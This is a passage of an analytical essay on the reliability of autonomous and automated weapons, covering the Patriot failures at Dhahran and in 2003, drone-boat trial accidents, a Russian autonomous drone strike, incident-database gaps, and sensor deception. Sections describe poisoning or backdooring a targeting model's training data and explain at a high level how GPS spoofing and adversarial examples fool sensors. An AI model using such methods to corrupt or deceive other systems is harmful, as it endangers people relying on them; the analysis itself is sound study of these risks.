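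Removing the crew can also remove the people who would have noticed a fault. Panter and Falcone (2022) argue in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* that equipment failures become harder to identify when computers take over the monitoring of a ship's engineering systems. This can happen without any enemy hacking. If nobody fixes the failures, the ship fails sooner, but fixing them puts people and ships at risk.

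Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, gives several reasons why people who continue to work alongside the machines may find the battlefield more confusing. One is that armed forces add tasks when a job gets easier. As fighters became easier to fly, their pilots took on radar, guided weapons and electronic attack. Another is that people guess intentions by imagining a mind like their own, whereas a neural network relies on statistical patterns. Hughes describes a RAND wargame in which, when a human player pulled forces back to calm a crisis, the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. Players then had to work out how the enemy, the enemy's machines and their own machines would each respond to a move.

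Hughes, an experienced A-10 pilot, is convincing about workload. But commanders choose how much to ask of a pilot, and a busy pilot with radar still knows more than an idle one without it. The wargame is relevant to software that interprets an enemy's intentions, but less so to a drone that only looks for tanks.

### Accidents without a single large cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them, because they are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it.

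Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable by itself. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Safety devices can prevent some of them, but each device adds a part that can interact with the rest.

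Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in *Army of None* (2018). The software is complex, the battlefield is even more complex, and the enemy looks for ways to make the two interact badly. Removing the operator also tightens the coupling, because nobody is there to stop the weapon after its first unexpected shot. Scharre therefore judges the risk partly by how much damage a weapon could do before a person regained control of it.

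By that measure, a small drone with one explosive charge poses limited danger. The theory applies better to an air-defence battery because it can fire repeatedly, as US Patriot batteries did at friendly aircraft in 2003. It also applies to a network that sends the same target list to hundreds of drones.

Other researchers have answered Perrow by pointing to organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier flight decks. Their safety depends on experienced people who watch constantly and can intervene, and full autonomy removes that protection during the attack. But Perrow's theory does not give an accident rate, so it cannot establish that an army with autonomous weapons would have more accidents than one with frightened, tired crews.

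### One fault in a hundred drones

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many copies of a system fail together. Suppose one commander launches 100 drones, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, for example because of a loose wire. Another commander launches 100 drones with identical software, which has a fault that disables all of them on 5 per cent of missions. Neither group has any other failures.

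| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.6 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Chance of losing more than 10 | 1.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Less than 1 in 10^130 | 5 per cent |

If faults are independent, the chance of losing all 100 drones is 0.05^100, which is effectively zero. The commander can expect a few losses on almost every mission and send a few extra drones to cover them. Spare drones with the same software would not help against the shared fault, because they would fail too.

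The shared fault also gives less warning. On 19 missions out of 20 the fleet works perfectly, and the commander has a slightly better than even chance of flying 13 missions without seeing the fault. By then the unit may depend on the drones and have sent its pilots elsewhere.

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two cases, and so do groups of people. A mistaken order can send a whole battalion down the wrong road, and panic spreads. But soldiers don't all carry out a bad order the same way, and one of them may question it. Variety among machines offers similar protection. Ukraine's roughly 400 types of drone slow the spread of software updates, but that variety also makes a single fault less likely to reach all of them.

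### When the data becomes a target

A shared fault is worse if an enemy can cause it. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) quotes Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast that data and judgment will become "attractive targets in strategic competition". To stop 100 pilots, an enemy has to jam, shell or deceive them in many different places, but corrupting the data behind one model, for instance by poisoning its training data, could affect every drone that uses it. The attack may be difficult and expensive, but affecting more drones adds little to its cost.

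Such corruption can also go unnoticed. A pilot whose screen fills with static can report the fault, but a corrupted model keeps producing boxes, labels and scores that look normal. If the model has a backdoor, the enemy can time the failure to coincide with an attack, when the defenders have most to lose.

Tampering with a model also does harm once a unit discovers it. The model's past successes are no longer a reason to trust it, because the tampering might have been designed to leave them alone. Unlike a wound to one pilot, which gives a commander no reason to distrust the others, tampering casts doubt on every drone that uses the model. The commander can ground them all, including those that would have worked, or have people check each target by hand, which brings back the delay that autonomy was supposed to remove. An enemy might even get part of this effect with a false but believable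 claim of tampering.

All of this describes the effects of successful data corruption without showing that it is likely, and an army that guards its data well may never suffer it.

### A wrong decision with every input in agreement

People can also act together on bad data. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

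Clausewitz warned of this danger, in which false reports confirm one another. Three reports are better evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. If three observers are each independently wrong one time in ten, all three are wrong together once in a thousand, but the rate is closer to once in ten if the second and third see what the first has led them to expect. The intercepts may have influenced what the snipers expected to see, although the account does not establish that they did.

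Ramos concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He thinks they lack the necessary judgment and that more data or computing power will not supply it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. He also concedes that an AI system combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

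That concession weakens his conclusion somewhat. An experienced officer with trusted men and good equipment used his judgment, and it failed. A machine given the same three reports would probably have failed too, so the episode is better evidence that both depend on data than that human judgment is superior. Software could have helped most by supplying information missing from those reports, such as an up-to-date position for every Ranger, but it would then have depended on those positions being right. The case supports using a machine to challenge an officer's decision more than it supports letting either of them decide alone.

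### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over the reliability of AI in weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department on 9 January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

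In a statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be counted on to show the judgment of trained troops. But he thought they might prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

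The Pentagon's response was mainly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. In February and March the department took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things, the first about authority and the second about reliability. A lawful use can still fail, so the Pentagon did not rebut Anthropic's doubts by claiming authority, but a supplier's doubts about its product do not settle who should weigh the risk in war. Anthropic's warning carries some weight because the company had a commercial reason to keep the contract, though it also had a reputation for caution to protect. The warning concerned large general-purpose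 models in early 2026. It is little evidence about the small programs that keep a truck in the centre of a drone's picture, which produced the gains that supporters of autonomy cite.

### Why moved friction may still be less friction

Supporters of autonomy can accept that friction moves and still argue that there is less of it afterwards. Watts expected friction to persist, but he provides some of their best evidence. In 112 air battles over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973, 81 per cent of the aircrews shot down had not noticed the attack or had noticed it too late to defend themselves. The US military later fitted F-15 fighters with JTIDS, a data link that showed each pilot the known friendly and hostile aircraft and the targets that others in the flight had chosen. These F-15s won by four to one or better against opponents equipped much like the American force of the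 1991 Gulf War.

The data link must have added some friction, since an error in the shared picture can mislead a pilot who relies on it, but it removed far more confusion than it added. That gain was real, although Watts warned that it would shrink once an enemy had something similar. The military theorist Antulio Echevarria, whom Hoffman also quotes, held that new weapons can raise or lower uncertainty in war but will probably never eliminate it, which still leaves plenty of room to reduce it.

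Moving friction out of combat may also make mistakes easier to correct, provided that somebody checks the work. A pilot who misidentifies a tractor has seconds to correct the mistake, but if an engineer mislabels a picture of one, a colleague can check the label the next day. The engineer is also not under fire, and so works with less of the danger and exertion that Clausewitz thought spoiled people's judgment.

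Even a common-mode failure can be worth accepting. Suppose 100 piloted drones would score 20 hits per mission, and software raises that to 40 but fails completely on one mission in twenty. The software still averages 38 hits, nearly twice what the pilots achieve. A commander who flies hundreds of missions and can survive a few with no hits should take the software. The choice is harder for a commander whose position depends on a single mission, and harder still if the enemy can choose when the software fails.

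## How machines fail when no enemy interferes

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has an unusually full public record of failures that no enemy caused, because investigators examined its mistakes in two wars. Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, so its failures are only indirect evidence about machine-learning models. But in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, much like the operator-supervised weapons described in the Pentagon's directive.

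### The rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and no Patriot missile was launched to intercept it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way a Patriot battery's computer handled time.

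To track a Scud, Patriot's radar first detects an object with the right characteristics. The computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should be next, then calculates an area of sky around that point, called the range gate. It processes only what appears inside the gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and can engage it.

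The clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart, as a whole number. Converting that count to seconds means multiplying it by 0.1. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, and Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting 0.1 off at that length makes it too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to

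3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate from a Scud:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot missile defense system could no longer track a Scud after running continuously for about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, assigned to protect the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar could detect the incoming Scud, but the computer then searched the wrong part of the sky. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time, would have reset its clock to zero.

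The rounding would have mattered much less in the war Patriot's designers expected. They built the system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected a battery to move after a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound.

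The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders avoided doing because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The Israeli data showed the range gate was off by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system fails at 50 per cent, so simple extrapolation would have given the 20-hour limit, but Army officials did not do the calculation. They assumed other units weren't running their systems for so long. On 16 February they released corrected software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

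The software correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. Officials blamed the time it took to arrange wartime transport, a delay much like that of Clausewitz's traveller, who found no horses. But the Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported from Army documents that the tape carrying the correction had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, which would mean it was already in the country when the Scud landed.

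GAO's investigators examined the programs and the machine instructions that caused the error, so the malfunction is well established. It explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but nobody can say that a Patriot would have hit the Scud if it had. The case fits the critics' view that friction moves, since programmers built in the error years before the war and soldiers died because of it. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, uses Dhahran to illustrate its argument that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only in the final tests, too late to change the basic design. At Dhahran the crew knew how long the battery had been running and the engineers knew that long runs caused errors, but nobody connected the two facts in time.

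### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March, local time, one unit hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. On 2 April another unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his ship from central Iraq.

The same system had done its main job, stopping ballistic missiles, well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight successes and a probable ninth. General unreliability therefore does not fully explain the shootings, which involved classification errors, missing identification signals and crew behaviour.

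Patriot's computer classifies objects partly by how they fly. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the computer classified it as one. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found the criteria far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of on the known threat from Iraq.

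Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on what the computer got wrong. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes an official summary in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators "increasingly confident", much as agreement among observers misled Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan. The summary did not explain the original mistake. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that radar interference created a false track where there was no missile. The Patriot interceptor's own seeker switched on near the end of its flight, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

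Both kinds of error seem to have occurred during the war. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery described tracks of missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system identified as missiles. Narrower classification criteria would help with misidentified aircraft but do little about interference that happens to resemble a ballistic missile.

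The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have kept it safe even with bad criteria. A battery sends a signal, and the aircraft's equipment replies that it is friendly. The encrypted version, Mode 4, was working at the battery, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without the cockpit showing it. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

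The software treated the missing reply as evidence that the object was hostile, which is dangerous when friendly equipment often fails. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. Many earlier exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The operators who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They followed their rules of engagement and their training. That training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, which encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

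After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give people a chance to check targets before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. According to Hawley, the officer directing the F/A-18 engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. According to the official summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the first accident helped cause the second. This is why he calls such events "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense.

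*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The 2003 record mostly supports this, since no operator could have rewritten the criteria or repaired the Tornado's IFF from the ground. But it gives less support to the idea that better design would have been enough. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he faults the Army for cutting its operators' training and experience after the Gulf War.

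After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot batteries' operations, barred them all from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval first, so a bigger Iraqi missile attack might have shown how much the loss of trust had weakened the defence, but no such attack came.

### Rare targets and false alarms

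Patriot had trouble in 2003 partly because it was searching for something rare. When targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they did for the vehicle detector in a town with few military vehicles. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. If it finds 95 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else, it will flag 19 targets and about 100 other objects.

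The detector finds 19 of the 20 targets. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,980 objects, or about 100. Of its 119 detections, only 19 are real:

19 ÷ (19 + 100) ≈ 16 per cent.

Five out of six detections are therefore wrong. If the detector found 100 per cent of targets instead of 95, it would add one correct detection and leave the 100 false ones. To make half of the detections correct, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless objects to about one in 525.

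Patriot's error rate was much lower than that, but real targets were also a much smaller share of the traffic. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot hit friendly aircraft twice, about once in 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count those two shootings were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements in the war.

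If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2 per cent of engagements. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that automating the defence would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. The designers had prepared for such an attack, but the crews mostly encountered allied aircraft.

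### When conditions change

The engagement rules in Patriot's automatic mode were also designed for a different kind of war. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that they came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a missile, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and cluttered radar returns. Hawley's early studies found the rules too "brittle" for this setting, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

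The corresponding problem in machine learning, distribution shift, can be harder to spot. An engineer can read Patriot's rules and ask whether they suit Iraq, but a trained model's assumptions are spread across its parameters and depend on which examples its builders happened to have.

Defense One reported in December 2021 that the US Air Force had trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence was about 90 per cent.

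A classifier can give a high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training data, because the score usually reflects how well the input fits one label compared with the others it has learned. A threshold that stops a weapon from firing at scores below 0.8, for example, gives little protection if the model gives a wrong label a score of 0.9.

Bad weather can make image-recognition software less accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images, identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Snow also hides tanks from people, so some of that drop may come from poorer images rather than from how the software handles snow. To separate the two causes, testers would have to show soldiers the same images, or retrain the software on snowy images and measure how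 much its accuracy improved.

These figures are out of date, since image recognition has improved a great deal and developers have replaced many of the models behind them. But armed forces seem to have published no comparable measurements of the models they use in 2026. Better scores on ordinary test images wouldn't show how those models perform in unfamiliar conditions, because the Air Force program also did well on familiar data. That would require measuring how much accuracy a current model loses on data from a sensor, season or region that its builders kept out of the training set.

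Tests of Patriot suggest that the problem persists in some form. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in trials of upgraded software, particularly when events went "off-script" and operators met situations they had not trained for. The software was not prepared for those situations either.

### Boats and drones in trials

Trials of autonomous vehicles provide newer evidence, though it comes mostly from journalists and unnamed officials. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The video in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025)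 shows the stalled boat adrift while the other approaches at high speed.

Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the towed vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers recovered him. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but the company defended its product.

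Something clearly went wrong with the machines in both cases. The explanation rests on one anonymous source, so it does not establish how much of the trouble came from software and how much from the crews' handling. If that explanation is right, the weak point was the connection between products from different companies. Each product could have passed its own tests and still failed when combined with the others.

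The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* collected failures at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, from reports in November 2025. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically after they failed to follow instructions. Stopping is usually safer than carrying on, though the July collision showed that a stopped boat is dangerous when others are moving. So many boats stopping in one incident looks like the common-mode failure that critics fear, but a single bad command could have caused it.

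Other failures on the list have little to do with autonomy. In August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, which could happen to any aircraft. The same month, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. In November, two Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* relays a test summary saying that one nosedived 8,000 feet and the other spiralled to the ground. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also reports that a Ghost X helicopter drone fell during Army training in Germany in January of that year. Without an inquiry like GAO's, a crash could be due to a broken control surface as easily as a faulty decision.

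Anduril replied, "We do fail … a lot." That is a reasonable answer about prototypes, since trials are meant to find faults before weapons are used in war. The trials are poor evidence of how finished weapons perform, but they do show that uncrewed systems still have plenty of ordinary engineering problems.

News reports from 2026 are mixed. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) covered the public version of a classified government audit of the Navy's progress. A week earlier, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a Saronic boat had picked up the crew. A single rescue, like a single collision, is weak evidence of average reliability, but this one took place outside a scheduled demonstration.

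### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a harder case, because the evidence comes from one side in a war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. It was a Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside them, a model that costs a few hundred dollars. They said one was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation, as well as code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

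According to this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software was to choose a propane tank. The drone did not get past a nearby building. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency story, says the drone crashed into a wall and attributes the claim that it was autonomous to Ukraine.

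The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, since a drone without a receiver cannot receive commands. The New York Times photographed computers in two other drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three. The cause of the crash is much less certain. The software may have failed to detect the building or had no means of avoiding it. A gust of wind, a damaged control surface or Ukrainian defences could also have caused such a light aircraft to hit the building. None of the accounts suggests that the software misidentified the civilians or the building as propane tanks, so the deaths are weak evidence about target recognition.

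Even if the flight had gone perfectly, the strike might have killed more of the people sheltering nearby, because the operators had chosen to blow up propane tanks in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is accurate, but they also chose the place, and a human pilot with the same orders would have created much of the same danger.

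### Why incident lists give no failure rate

Several public lists of AI accidents contain mistakes about these cases. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the drone independently selected and struck the petrol station. In Meduza's account, the operator chose the station and the drone missed it. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes the boat accidents to AI malfunctions, although Reuters's source also blamed people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes the Patriot that killed White as the Navy's, but it belonged to the Army.

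Even with all of these errors corrected, the lists would not give a failure rate, because a rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and the lists contain only failures. Suppose one drone model has three entries and another has 30. If armies flew the first 30 times and the second 30,000 times, the first failed 100 times as often per flight.

Even the record of failures is incomplete. The California collision became public because somebody gave Reuters a video. A drone that destroys itself behind enemy lines may leave no witness, and an army has little reason to report it. Ukraine says that Russia began testing the drones used in the Zaporizhzhia attacks there in May and that some failed to detonate, but there is no public total of launches. Without that total, a record of three deaths could reflect 20 flights or 2,000.

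The 2003 Patriot shootings are unusual because investigators counted how often the system was used, but the failure rate still depends on what counts as a use. Patriot hit a friendly aircraft in 18 per cent of its engagements, or once in about 20,000 friendly sorties. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation lower still. The rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, and the rate per engagement to an officer deciding whether to approve the next launch.

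People also disagree about which events to include. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* reported that the Patriot system attacked friendly targets in three of the 12 times it was used, while Hawley counted two of 11. The Defense Science Board also listed three friendly-fire incidents, but in one of them a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

### How often people make the same mistakes

Aircrews also make identification errors, as in the third incident, when the Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and reported that all six aircrew survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with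 the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a pilot. Investigators had not yet established the cause.

In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely. The mistake closely resembles the Patriot system's mistake in 2003, but a warship's crew relies on automated sensors and displays, so this case cannot separate human error from machine error.

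Like the AI lists, these incidents lack a denominator. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* that the Navy's total of Class A mishaps, its most serious category, reached a ten-year high for aircraft and vessels. That total lacks a denominator too. Most naval aircraft and ships still have crews, so people were probably involved in many of the accidents. But without flying hours and days at sea, the total cannot show whether a crewed boat is safer than an uncrewed one.

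According to 2024 figures on Maven reported by Bloomberg, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the software. The software's speed could still give it an advantage if it searched images that no soldier had time to open, but each extra image also adds to the chances of a false alarm.

In Ukraine, terminal guidance seems to roughly double average pilots' hit rate once a person has picked the target. On the available figures, machines have been better than most people at steering into a chosen target, but they were much worse than soldiers at recognising targets in the last public comparison.

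## Whether an enemy can deceive the sensors

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that happened to resemble a missile. An enemy can try to cause such mistakes deliberately by changing what a weapon's sensors receive. Armies used jamming, spoofing and decoys long before machine learning existed, and these methods also work against people. Adversarial examples are a newer method that exploits the way a trained model processes its input. A person looking at the same scene usually notices at most an odd pattern.

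### How the methods work

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint when they arrive. A jammer on the ground can drown them out because it is closer. A jammed weapon has to rely on its motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the position after *t* seconds is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × *t*², which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Jamming alone should therefore do less harm to a shell that flies for a minute than to a drone that flies for half an hour.

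Spoofing takes more skill. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of driverless cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that a false satellite signal must match the real one in frequency, phase and timing. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error produces a large error in distance. The false position can start close to the true one and then drift away from it. The receiver keeps reporting a position, with no indication that it is wrong.

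A decoy such as an inflatable tank needs only to look like the tanks in a model's training data, whereas an adversarial example depends on arithmetic. A model turns the numbers in an image into a score for each label, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change to each number would raise or lower each score. An attacker changes all of them slightly in the direction that hurts the correct label. Suppose, to simplify, that a score is a weighted sum of 3,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and that the weights have an average size of 0.5. Changing each number by 0.01 would be hard for a person to see, but together the changes shift the score by

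3,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, since about half would raise the score and the rest would lower it. But an enemy who has not broken into the weapon's computer cannot edit its images, and has to put the pattern on something the camera will see.

| Method | Effect on the weapon | Effect on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Loses its satellite position | Loses it too, but can steer by landmarks |
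| Spoofing | Accepts a false position | Believes the receiver unless the view contradicts it |
| Decoy | Detects a target that is not there | Often makes the same mistake |
| Adversarial example | Misses or mislabels an object | Usually recognises the object |

Sensors also respond to some signals they were not designed to detect. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in a separate review also abbreviated *SoK*, describe microphones that react to ultrasound or laser light, and motion sensors that register false movement because certain sounds make their tiny moving parts resonate. They note that many of these attacks come from laboratory work and may be less practical elsewhere.

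### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The best wartime evidence concerns satellite-guided shells, bombs and rockets that fly to coordinates a person has chosen. They are not autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition, but an autonomous weapon that navigates by satellite has the same weakness.

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and in flight the shell steers by motion sensors that satellite fixes keep correcting. A 2023 analysis cited by Kyiv Post described it as accurate to within four metres. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of the shell, which the Sun Journal carried in May 2024. According to them, more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10 per cent over the next several months because of Russian jamming of GPS, the American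 satellite navigation system.

In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Patt (2024) described a steeper fall, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. Patt credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. In each account the shell nearly stopped working, but the accounts differ on how well it had worked before and how fast it failed. The Japan Times (2024) also reported the collapse, but it drew on the same body of Ukrainian research, so it adds little independent support.

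Jamming probably explains most of the fall, though perhaps not all of it. According to the Ukrainian assessment, the figures for the later months are less certain because crews fired far fewer shells and nobody observed where many of them landed. Ukraine had similar trouble with guided shells from other Western countries, including some that did not use GPS. Those shells must have declined for another reason, which could have affected Excalibur too. Crews were also giving up on Excalibur because each shot needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

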